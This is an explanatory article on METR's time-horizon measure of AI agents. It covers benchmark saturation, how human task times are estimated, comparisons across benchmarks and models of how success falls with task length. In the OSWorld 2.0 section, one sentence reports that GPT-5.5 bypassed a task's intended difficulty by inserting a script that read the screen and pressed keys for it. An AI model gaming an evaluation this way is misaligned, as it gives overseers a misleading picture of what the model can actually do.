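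Errors in human times can also shift the whole scale. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis but treated the human times as uncertain, which made the confidence intervals for the horizons 14% wider. Accounting for failed human attempts, instead of averaging only the successes, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so a horizon of 110 minutes would become roughly 140 to 160 minutes. A similar correction to every horizon changes how many hours correspond to each level of ability, but has much less effect on the finding that longer tasks are harder.

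### What happens when agents pass nearly every task

To estimate an agent's horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent passes and tasks that it fails. By early 2026, tasks that agents failed had become scarce. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The agent had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks remained that could set an upper limit on its horizon. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", the limit of what METR considers reliable.

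Two imaginary agents show why the interval becomes so wide. One has a horizon of 16 hours and the other a horizon of 64 hours, and both have the β of 0.86 from the worked example:

| Task length | Predicted success, 16-hour horizon | Predicted success, 64-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 97% |
| 8 hours | 64% | 86% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 66% |

The second agent's horizon is four times as long, but on one-hour tasks the two differ by only five or six percentage points, which a couple of faulty tasks could hide. The difference is larger on long tasks, but TH1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and repeated runs on the same tasks can't make up for the small number. The information that one run gives about the horizon is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so it is greatest when p is 50%. If β is known, a run with a 50% chance of success gives about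 as much information as 13 runs with a 98% chance.

As agents approach the top of the suite, the measured correlation between task length and success weakens even if longer tasks are still harder, so a weak correlation there is poor evidence that length has stopped mattering. An agent that passes 99% of short tasks and 96% of long ones will show almost no correlation, just as GPT-2 would if it attempted only tasks of an hour or more and failed nearly all of them. The few remaining failures also strongly affect the fitted curve. Suppose that an agent passes 225 of 228 tasks and fails one of 5 minutes, one of 40 minutes and one of 10 hours. The two shorter failures might be due to broken scoring programs, but they would still make the curve nearly flat and push the estimated horizon far beyond the longest task.

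Adding long tasks helps narrow the uncertainty in horizon estimates. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times its estimated horizon under the original suite and 2.3 times under TH1.1, which has about twice as many tasks of eight hours or more.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus objects that Mythos Preview exhausted the suite only at a 50% success rate. He argues that METR's existing tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement if it required 80% or 95%. He is right about 80%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam gives the model an 80% horizon of 4 hours, well within the range of METR's tasks. If its 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours, β is 1 and the same curve gives a 95% horizon of about 50 minutes.

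However, the suite is less useful at a 95% success rate than Marcus implies. Kwa and colleagues said they couldn't measure horizons at that level with confidence, and METR says a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Faulty tasks also matter more at high success rates. If one short task in 50 has a broken scoring program, even a perfect agent can't exceed 98% on those tasks, so it has no 99% horizon. High reliability matters a great deal to users, but measuring it requires a larger and cleaner set of tasks than the one METR built to find the 50% point.

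### The November 2026 update and tasks from real work

METR published another update on 20 November 2026, with a new group of tasks, TH2. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evaluations of public models that bear on how much AI can speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks estimated to take humans far longer than earlier ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker on tasks that require judgment than on coding.

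Two of the judgment tasks had clear results. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither result shows whether success falls with length, since a model could fail at designing an evaluation because the work is long or because no program can check it. The second explanation is plausible because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, has worked best in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. If it is correct, adding long, open-ended tasks to a suite would make success appear to fall more steeply with length than it does among tasks of one kind.

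OpenAI's figures for its own research work offer a comparison outside METR's suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in an edition from November, estimates how often its agents succeed on tasks that its researchers might otherwise do themselves:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Tasks in the second group are about twice as long as those in the first, and their odds of failure were 2.0 times as high in March and 1.6 times as high in October, compared with 1.8 in the worked example. There are only two data points per month, and both the success rates and the human times are OpenAI's estimates. Even so, length had a similar effect on tasks that nobody designed for a benchmark, which is encouraging for METR's approach.

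Agents succeed much less often on OpenAI's tasks than on METR's tasks of the same length. Naam calculates that, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, agents succeed 80% of the time on OpenAI's tasks that take a human about 16 minutes. On similar tasks at Google, the figure is about 9 minutes. He estimates that METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's, but he extrapolated the METR-style horizon from a general index of AI capability. The ratio is 15 if the 4 hours he gives for Mythos Preview are used instead. People who know a project well may work up to ten times faster than the outsiders whom METR timed, which could account for much of the gap. Naam attributes the rest to real work being messier than benchmark tasks, since benchmark designers favour tasks that a program can score.

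OpenAI's results also vary more between kinds of work than between its two length groups. Its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those with launching runs, and 25% of those with writing code for the systems that serve its models to users.

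## Other benchmarks: where longer tasks are harder for AI and where they are not

On most other benchmarks with some data on how long tasks take people, AI systems also fail more often as tasks get longer, though on some the relation is much weaker than on METR's tasks. Questions about an hour-long video are only a little harder for AI models than questions about a two-minute one. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles took people under three minutes, yet AI systems failed nearly all of them in early 2025.

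### Where the times come from

METR timed people on most of the tasks in its 2025 suite, but few other benchmarks have such data. Researchers usually rely on annotators' estimates, exam time limits or the length of a recorded demonstration. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a July 2025 comparison of nine benchmarks, shows how rough these substitutes can be. For MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. METR then used his times to estimate how long every problem at the same level would take.

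Such substitutes cause two kinds of error, with opposite effects. Random errors make the relation between length and failure look weaker than it is. For one benchmark of computer use, annotators chose ranges such as "2–5 hours", and the researchers used the midpoint, 3.5 hours. If failure rises with length as steeply as is typical in METR's suite, a five-hour task has about twice the odds of failure of a two-hour task, but both could be recorded as 3.5 hours.

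The other error makes the relation look stronger. Annotators tend to write down long times for tasks that look hard, so their estimates already include a judgement of difficulty. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's coding agent Codex, tested a language model's estimates of human times for 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average of the five fastest human times and 0.69 with the site's difficulty score, so they tracked difficulty at least as closely as time. They also left more than half of the variation in human times unexplained, though the five fastest solvers are an unusual group to predict.

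### METR's comparison across domains

METR has each model's result on every task in its own suite, but most public leaderboards give only an overall percentage, and one number can't determine both a model's horizon and the steepness of its curve. If a benchmark had separate scores for easy, medium and hard tasks, METR found the horizon and steepness that best fitted them. If it had only an overall score, METR assumed the average steepness of its own suite and found the horizon that would produce that score. Benchmarks with only an overall score, such as the computer-use test OSWorld, can't provide evidence that longer tasks are harder, because METR assumed this to estimate the horizons.

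METR also accounted for guessing. On a question with four options, the curve levels off at 25% instead of zero. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, it levels off at 0.1%.

On METR's own suite, each doubling of task length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8 on average. METR dropped a benchmark from its main analysis if this factor was below 1.28 for more than half of the models, because a horizon would then mean little. At a factor of 1.8, the success rate falls from 80% to 50% when tasks become about five times as long. At 1.28, the same fall requires tasks nearly 50 times as long, a wider range than many benchmarks cover.

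LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, passed this test easily, with much steeper curves than METR's own tasks. But the human times came from Kwa's recollection of practising for job interviews, when easy problems took him about 8 minutes, medium ones 20 and hard ones 40. METR calculated that hard problems would have to take 40 times as long as easy ones, rather than five, for the steepness to match its own suite. This implies that the odds of failure roughly quadruple with each doubling of the assumed length. METR suspects that the hard problems are harder in ways that don't add much time, such as needing an idea that most people never have.

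The relation was also strong on a mock version of the AIME, but the task lengths there partly reflect how often people fail. The exam allows 180 minutes for 15 questions, and METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. It then adjusted each time for a strong student's estimated success rate, which falls from 98% on the first question to 10% on the last. The adjusted length is the total time people would spend if they tried the question one after another until somebody solved it. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, a 24-minute question that one student in ten can solve has an adjusted length of four hours. The adjustment makes the last question about 49 times as long as the first, instead of five times.

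That adjustment is a reasonable way to combine time with difficulty, but it weakens the AIME as a test of whether time alone predicts failure. The same is true of LiveCodeBench, where METR attached times to existing difficulty labels. Both benchmarks are good evidence that AI models tend to fail the problems people also find hard, but much weaker evidence about whether an easy problem that takes 40 minutes would be harder for a model than one that takes eight.

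GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and two experts recorded how long they took on each one. Questions that took the experts longer seemed clearly harder for GPT-4 Turbo but hardly any harder for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The set is small and its range of times is narrow, so the estimates are noisy. A model that answers most of the questions correctly also has little room for its failure rate to vary with length.

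### Why a long video is not a long task

Video-MME, which asks questions about videos of different lengths, failed METR's test. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under 2 minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If the videos in these groups are typically one minute and 45 minutes long, each doubling of length multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by only about 1.15. METR estimated that success would fall below 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes, which would give a 2024 model a time horizon of more than 16 hours.

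METR used the length of the video as the human time, but this is a poor guide even to how long people take to answer a question about the video. They can skip ahead, play it faster or search for the relevant scene.

METR tested whether irrelevant footage fully explained the weak relation between video length and difficulty for AI. It ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions in another benchmark, CG-Bench, which marks the video segments that contain each answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered success by an estimated 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3. On METR's own tasks, a doubling near the horizon lowers success by about 14 points. Removing the irrelevant footage therefore did little to restore the relation between length and difficulty.

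METR's explanation is that the number of steps needed to answer a question doesn't grow with the length of the video. A question about the colour of a car takes one observation whether the car is on screen for five seconds or five minutes, but a longer programming task usually contains more decisions that can go wrong. The video results don't rule out a relation between failure and the time people take to answer, but METR found no data on those times and couldn't test for one.

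METR found no significant correlation between the price of a job and o1's success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with known prices. Expensive jobs might be expected to take longer and be harder, which would make price a usable substitute for time. The result surprised METR's researchers because the work resembles tasks on which human time predicts success well.

### Computer use in OSWorld 2.0

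OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, tests agents on long office and creative work on a simulated desktop. In *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab and collaborators describe 108 tasks, such as filing a travel claim with evidence from a bank account, an email inbox and an earlier claim. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Two annotators gave a time range for each task, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the two midpoints.

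An agent earns partial credit for meeting checkpoints, of which each task has about 27 on average. The researchers called a task hard for agents if the mean partial score of five models was below 0.3, and easy if it was above 0.7. They grouped the tasks by human time:

| Estimated human time | Share of tasks hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
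| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |

Longer tasks were more often hard, but only 11.1% of the tasks under 30 minutes were easy for agents. *OSWORLD 2.0* attributes the difficulty of the short tasks to demands that people hardly notice. In one booking task, a promotional pop-up drifts across the screen. A person clicks its close button, but an agent works from occasional screenshots, and by the time it clicks, the button has moved. Agents also have trouble checking whether an edited image or video looks right.

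The 44.4% figure for short tasks represents only four tasks out of nine, so the true rate for tasks of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 80%. The group sizes are inferred from the published percentages, which fit only one division of the 108 tasks, with 9 in the shortest group, 61 in the middle and 38 in the longest. The explanation is also less certain than the examples suggest. Six tasks in the benchmark have a continuously changing screen, and GPT-5.5 completed three of them and Claude Opus 4.7 two, a higher share than either completed overall. On at least one task, however, GPT-5.5 avoided the difficulty by inserting a script that read the screen and pressed the keys for it.

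The share of tasks that agents completed in full, meeting every checkpoint, gives a second view of the same benchmark:

| Estimated human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24% | 20% | 12% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19% | 19% | 14% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 17% | 17% | 8% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

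Success changed little on tasks of up to about two and a quarter hours. GPT-5.5's success rate fell only from 24% (six of 25 tasks) to 17% (four of 24). On longer tasks, it completed one of 38.

*OSWORLD 2.0* contrasts its results with those of Kwa and colleagues and concludes that trends from software tasks carry over only partly to computer use. In both studies, though, longer tasks are harder for agents. The clearer difference is in success rates. Agents that can finish many software tasks of several hours completed no more than a quarter of these desktop tasks of under 45 minutes, so a time horizon measured on software tasks would badly overstate what agents can do on the desktop tasks.

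### Length in actions rather than minutes

*InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measures task length by counting actions, which avoids having to estimate human time. The benchmark, released in October 2026, tests AI models as assistants to someone wearing a camera. The assistant sees what the wearer sees and gives spoken-style instructions, and a second AI model plays the wearer in a simulated building. In one task, the assistant guides a new laboratory worker who has to put away 14 bottles of chemicals and clear up broken glass. The assistant passes only if every required object ends up in the right place and state.

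The 120 tasks form six families of 20, including guidance, planning, finding lost objects and making everyday decisions. The length of a task is the number of actions in the best available reference solution. Counting the assistant's own actions would be misleading, because a failing assistant may send the wearer in circles until the run ends. Lengths are then rescaled within each family so that the shortest task is 0 and the longest is 1. For example, in a family whose solutions range from 4 to 24 actions, a 14-action task would be 0.5.

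Across eight models, success fell by 43 percentage points from the shortest tasks in a family to the longest (95% interval 29 to 58 points). This is a large effect on a benchmark where the best model passed only 41.7% of all tasks. The researchers grouped the eight results on each task when they calculated the interval, so it doesn't treat the 960 runs on 120 tasks as independent. Success declined with task length in 45 of the 48 combinations of model and task family.

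Comparing tasks within families matters because the kinds of task differ so much. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 85% of the decision tasks but only 20% of the guidance tasks. A decision often depends on a single judgement, such as which supplier is cheaper, while guidance involves following the wearer's progress over many steps. Pooling all 120 tasks would make some of that gap look like an effect of length. Comparing guidance tasks only with other guidance tasks avoids this problem, and is a better control than METR had when it combined one-second choices with programming tasks in a single curve.

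It doesn't remove differences inside a family. Wang and colleagues point out that longer tasks may also involve more searching, more objects or stricter safety rules, any of which could cause the failures. They call the result provisional, partly because they had to reconstruct some of the lengths from saved runs. Action counts also ignore how long each action takes, so opening a refrigerator counts the same as cooking a dish. Because the scale is relative to each family, nobody can convert the 43-point fall into an effect per doubling and compare it with METR's figure of 1.8.

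### Short for people, hard for AI

Some benchmarks contain tasks that people finish quickly but AI systems fail, at least for a time. Each task in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2025, it put the average human score at 60% and the score of OpenAI's o1-pro at about 1%.

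*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which 407 people from varied occupations, with no special training, made 13,405 attempts at individual test grids. They spent a median of 2.3 minutes on each attempt and 2.2 minutes on each successful one, and took an average of 2.7 minutes to complete a task. They solved 62% of the grids they tried, including many that the designers later discarded, and 66% of the grids in the tasks the designers kept. Counted by whole task, the success rate was 75%.

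In May 2025, the best AI systems, including o3, scored 3% on the same benchmark. The curve in the earlier worked example would give o3 a success rate of about 96% on a task that takes humans 2.7 minutes. Human time therefore predicted o3's result very poorly, even though it predicted average success on METR's suite well.

ARC-AGI-2 shows that such tasks exist, but not how common they are. Its designers looked for puzzles that people find easy and AI systems find hard, and kept only those that at least two people had solved. METR warns that benchmarks built this way may not represent economically valuable work. The low score also doesn't show whether longer puzzles are harder than shorter ones within the benchmark, where the range of human times is probably too narrow for a good test.

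The exception also didn't last. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 95%. The puzzles presumably still take people two or three minutes each, but the best AI system has gone from failing nearly all of them to failing about one in 20.

In 2025, the research institute Epoch AI noted that tasks in the first version of OSWorld took people a median of about 112 seconds and that people succeeded on about 73% of them, while the best AI system scored 42.5%. The benchmark's designers had traced more than three-quarters of a sample of earlier failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. A system that can't click in the right place will fail both one-minute and ten-minute tasks. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on a revised version of the benchmark.

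Epoch AI also gave an example of a long task that AI systems could already do well: retrieving information from texts that would take most people days to read. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.1% on one such test. As with video, people need a long time mainly because there is so much material to get through, and a model can read it quickly and with little risk of error.

The time people spend on an attempt can also be a misleading measure of task length. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a successor made up of short interactive games and reports 2,893 attempts by 486 members of the public. Successful attempts lasted a median of 8.1 minutes, and failed ones 5.9 minutes. People who failed had often stopped early, so averaging all the attempts would make the games that people often quit look short.

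### Inferring human time from AI results

If difficulty for AI rises steadily with human time, researchers can reverse the calculation and estimate how long a task takes people from how often AI models fail it. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, attempt this with item response theory. Their model gives the chance of success as

p = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the ability of the AI model, b is the difficulty of the task and a measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. On METR's 170 tasks, the difficulty estimated in this way rose in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, with an R² of 0.81. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

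This is close to the R² of about 0.8 that Kwa and colleagues found with simple averages. It shows that their result doesn't depend on how they measured difficulty, but because it comes from the same tasks, it is not independent evidence about other kinds of work.

Liu and colleagues then used the line to predict human times on other benchmarks, and reported good agreement with the available times for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. Cybench consists of cybersecurity challenges from four competitions. Its times are those of the first people to solve each challenge, and range from under 5 minutes to over 24 hours. These are the fastest times among many competitors, so they should be shorter than a typical expert would need, and they also depend on how many people tried. Liu and colleagues left out the challenges that no AI model had solved, because their difficulty can't be estimated from the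 data. That was sensible, but it may have removed short challenges that every model failed, which would have counted against the method.

Estimates of human time based on AI success rates can be far off, as they are for ARC-AGI-2. On the o3 curve from the worked example, o3's 3% success rate in May 2025 corresponds to a task of about 100 hours, which is more than 2,000 times the actual human time. The method is safest on benchmarks that resemble METR's tasks, and checking whether an unfamiliar benchmark does requires at least a sample of human times.

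### The benchmarks compared

Each factor in this table is the number by which the odds of failure multiply when task length doubles. The factors for LiveCodeBench and Video-MME are rough calculations from METR's published figures.

| Suite | Source of times | Strength of the relation | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's suite | Mostly timed attempts; estimates for many long tasks | Strong: factor of about 1.8 | Nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes |
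| LiveCodeBench | One person's typical time for each difficulty label | Very strong: factor of about 4 | Times follow the difficulty labels |
| Mock AIME | Exam time limit, adjusted for human success | Strong | Human failure is part of the length |
| GPQA Diamond | Two experts' times | Visible for a weaker model, weak for a stronger one | Few questions and a narrow range of times |
| Video-MME | Length of the video | Weak: factor of about 1.15 | People can skip through the video |
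| CG-Bench | Length of the relevant footage | None detected | One model tested |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Midpoints of two annotators' ranges | Moderate: 44% of the shortest tasks hard for agents, 76% of the longest | Only nine tasks under 30 minutes |
| InteractiveWorld | Actions in a reference solution | Strong: 43-point fall within families | Provisional; lengths relative to each family |
| Cybench | First solve in a competition | Positive, through predicted times | Omits challenges that no model solved |
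| ARC-AGI-2 | Timed attempts | Not tested within the suite | Under 3 minutes for people, but AI scored at most 3% in May 2025 |

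## Explanations for the decline and the shape of the curve

A longer task may be harder for an AI system because it gives the system more chances to make a mistake, or because it is more likely to include something the system can't do at all. Several researchers have tried to infer the cause from the shape of METR's curves of success rate against task length, but quite different causes can produce similar shapes.

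### A task as a chain of steps

The simplest account treats a task as a chain of steps in which one mistake ruins the attempt. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, assume that an agent gets each step right with the same probability p, whatever happened before, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ, and the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

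n = ln s / ln p

An agent with a 99% chance of success per step has a 50% chance of completing a chain of about 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps. A test made of single steps would hardly separate these two agents, since their expected scores differ by only 0.9 percentage points, yet the second can complete tasks ten times as long with the same odds.

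Sinha and colleagues gave language models a very easy task and made it longer. Each model received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model did not have to plan or use outside knowledge, and the hundredth step was about as easy as the first, so any fall in success came from length. The effect of length is hard to isolate in METR's tasks because the longer ones also differ in content.

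All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without a mistake. A constant success rate of 95.5% per step would produce that result, but the model's success rate was higher than this at the start and lower later.

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether a model's earlier errors made later ones more likely. They rewrote the model's previous answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to its last total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy was somewhat lower than at the first turn even after an error-free history, and it fell further as the share of planted mistakes rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history,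 but planted mistakes still lowered their accuracy.

Sinha and colleagues found that earlier errors led to further errors in models that answered directly, but not in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason at length before answering. The reasoning models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because they worked out each turn without referring back to their old answers.

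Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add up 120. If their accuracy per step was constant, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,750 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro made about one in 540.

These experiments show that length alone can cause failure, but not that it causes most failures on realistic tasks. An agent writing software can run its program, see an error message and fix the fault. If it makes a mistake at one step in 100 but fixes nine out of ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves a mistake unfixed, and the task length at which it has even odds of success rises from 69 steps to 693. On HCAST tasks, a single mistake rarely carries a penalty.

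### The constant-hazard model

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) of Oxford University applied a similar idea to METR's results, replacing steps with minutes of human work. His model has a constant hazard rate, which means that the chance of failing in the next minute of task length, given no failure so far, is always the same. Success then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance:

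success = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the task length and h, the 50% time horizon, is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord's model doesn't require identifying the steps in a task, because an hour's work carries the same risk whether it is counted as one task or as six ten-minute tasks.

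The half-life also determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about 1/69. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the constant-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. But Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, compared with 3.1 times under a constant hazard rate, so METR's fitted curves are shallower than the model predicts.

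Ord fitted his curve to METR's results for six agents. It fit some better than METR's logistic curve and others worse, and he judged the two about equally good. He preferred his own because it is simpler, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. He didn't test the fit formally, but said that someone should.

The human results fitted a constant hazard rate less well. People succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard rate would give them a 6% chance on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better than AI agents at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that METR's human curve combines people of different ability, which would slow the decline even if each person had a constant hazard rate. Random errors in the recorded task lengths would slow it too.

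### Project Euler and the cost of searching

In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) tested the exponential decline on a different set of tasks, the mathematics problems on the website Project Euler, which people solve with a mixture of insight and programming. Their data cover 3,840 attempts by AI models at 50 of these problems. They measured the length of each problem as the geometric mean of the five fastest human solution times.

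Holmes and Schmitt grouped the Project Euler problems by length and found that an exponential curve had a median R² of 0.92 across the 22 model configurations with the most data. They call this moderate support, because grouping removes much of the scatter between individual problems. The fit is also poor evidence that solving a problem involves a chain of steps, because many Project Euler problems depend on finding one good way to simplify the calculation, and a solver who finds it may have little left to do.

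They cite more direct evidence that the success rates for separate demands multiply. In MATH², a benchmark whose problems each combine several mathematical skills, the success rate was close to the product of the rates for the separate skills. A model that succeeds 90% of the time with one skill and 80% with another would solve about 72% of problems that need both.

Holmes and Schmitt also examined a search-based explanation proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers. In his account, people and machines both look for a proof among many candidates. Machines check candidates faster, but people rule out more of them in advance, so machines should fall behind as proofs get longer. Holmes and Schmitt tested a version in which the number of tokens a model uses per correct answer grows as a power of human time. An exponent above 1 would mean that token use grows faster than human time.

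The exponent was below 1 for 20 of the 25 configurations that Holmes and Schmitt could fit. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.64, so the model used about 56% more tokens on a problem that took people twice as long. This is evidence against Gowers's explanation only for problems that a configuration solved at least half the time, because Holmes and Schmitt excluded the rest. A model that runs out of good ideas would do so mainly on the excluded problems.

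### Mixtures of easy and hard tasks

A smooth curve for a whole suite can also be misleading about what happens within each task. Imagine a suite with two kinds of task, in equal numbers at every length. An agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on the hard kind and four hours on the easy kind, and its hazard rate never changes during a task. The last column shows a single constant hazard rate with the same 50% horizon as the whole suite:

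| Task length | Hard kind | Easy kind | Whole suite | One constant hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 63% | 97% | 80% | 86% |
| 45 minutes | 13% | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% | 16% |
| 4 hours | 0% | 50% | 25% | 2% |
| 8 hours | 0% | 25% | 13% | 0.1% |

The suite as a whole appears to have a falling hazard rate. Adding 15 minutes to a 15-minute task cuts the success rate by a fifth, from 73% to 58%, while adding 15 minutes to a four-hour task cuts it only from 25% to 24%. This happens because the agent fails nearly all the hard four-hour tasks, so almost all its successes at that length are on easy tasks, where the risk per minute was low from the start. The averages are therefore not evidence that the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

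In this example, the 80% horizon is 10 minutes and the 50% horizon is 45 minutes, a ratio of 4.5. This ratio is within the range Kwa and colleagues reported, so a mixture of tasks could explain why METR's curves are shallower than Ord's model predicts. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote.

A similar effect appears when AI systems can try each question many times. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes, citing earlier research, that if all questions were equally hard, the remaining failures would shrink exponentially with more attempts. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, so the overall curve has a different shape.

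Success can decline with task length even if an agent makes no random mistakes. Suppose one step in 100 is of a kind that the agent always gets wrong. A 69-step task then has about a 50% chance of containing no such step, and success falls with length exactly as it does for an agent that makes a random mistake once in 100 steps. Only repeated runs of the same task distinguish the two agents. The agent that makes random mistakes will pass some runs and fail others, whereas the one that lacks a particular ability will get the same result every time.

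Repeated runs suggest that consistent failure is common. Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI system's runs on a given task all had the same result in 83% of cases. They would have expected about 60% if runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on task length. The expected figure is already high because most tasks are much shorter or much longer than a given system's horizon, so uniform results are likely. The excess means that runs on the same task share a cause of success or failure. A chain of steps can still explain the decline if longer tasks are more likely to include a step beyond the agent's ability, but in that case another attempt will seldom help.

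### Does the hazard rate fall?

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long people or machines survive. It adds one number to Ord's model, the shape κ:

success = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. If κ is above 1, the hazard rate rises with task length, as it would if early errors led to more errors later. If κ is below 1, the hazard rate falls.

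Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every AI system. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading systems and about 0.37 for people. The AI values are consistent with METR's 80% horizons, because a 50% horizon four to six times as long as the 80% horizon corresponds to a κ between 0.82 and 0.63. The human curve is very shallow. With a κ of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, people would have a 95% chance of completing a five-second task and a 22% chance of completing a 12-hour one.

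In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord wrote that this result had persuaded him to give up his constant hazard rate. He noted that any two-parameter curve will fit better than a special case of itself, but he was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every system. Hamilton took this to mean that agents overcome problems as they work, and that people do so more effectively.

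The data don't support so strong a conclusion. All the systems attempted the same tasks, so if the suite mixes easy and hard tasks, κ will be below 1 for every system, as in the two-kind example. Their agreement therefore isn't independent confirmation. METR's data also record only how each run ended, not when the agent made a fatal mistake. Hamilton himself warned that length and difficulty are too closely linked in these data to separate.

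The fit also can't show which curve is right. The Weibull curve did better for seven AI systems and the logistic curve for another seven, with a slight overall advantage for the logistic. The table below gives all three curves the 110-minute horizon from the earlier worked example for o3:

| Task length | Constant hazard rate | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Logistic, β = 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 96% | 98% |
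| 22 minutes | 87% | 77% | 80% |
| 55 minutes | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| 110 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 hours 40 minutes | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| 8 hours | 5% | 19% | 22% |
| 30 hours | under 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

The Weibull and logistic curves differ by at most about three percentage points between 22 minutes and eight hours, which is far too little to detect with so few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum essay from December 2025, points out that only 14 tasks in the original suite took between one and four hours.

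The choice of curve matters much more at high success rates. In this example, the 99% horizon is 96 seconds with a constant hazard rate, 32 seconds on the logistic curve and 6 seconds on the Weibull. For the curves Hamilton fitted, Ord puts the Weibull's 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic's. He slightly prefers the Weibull as the more plausible account of how attempts fail, but concludes that nobody knows how long a task AI agents can complete with 99% reliability.

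### METR's tests of its own curve

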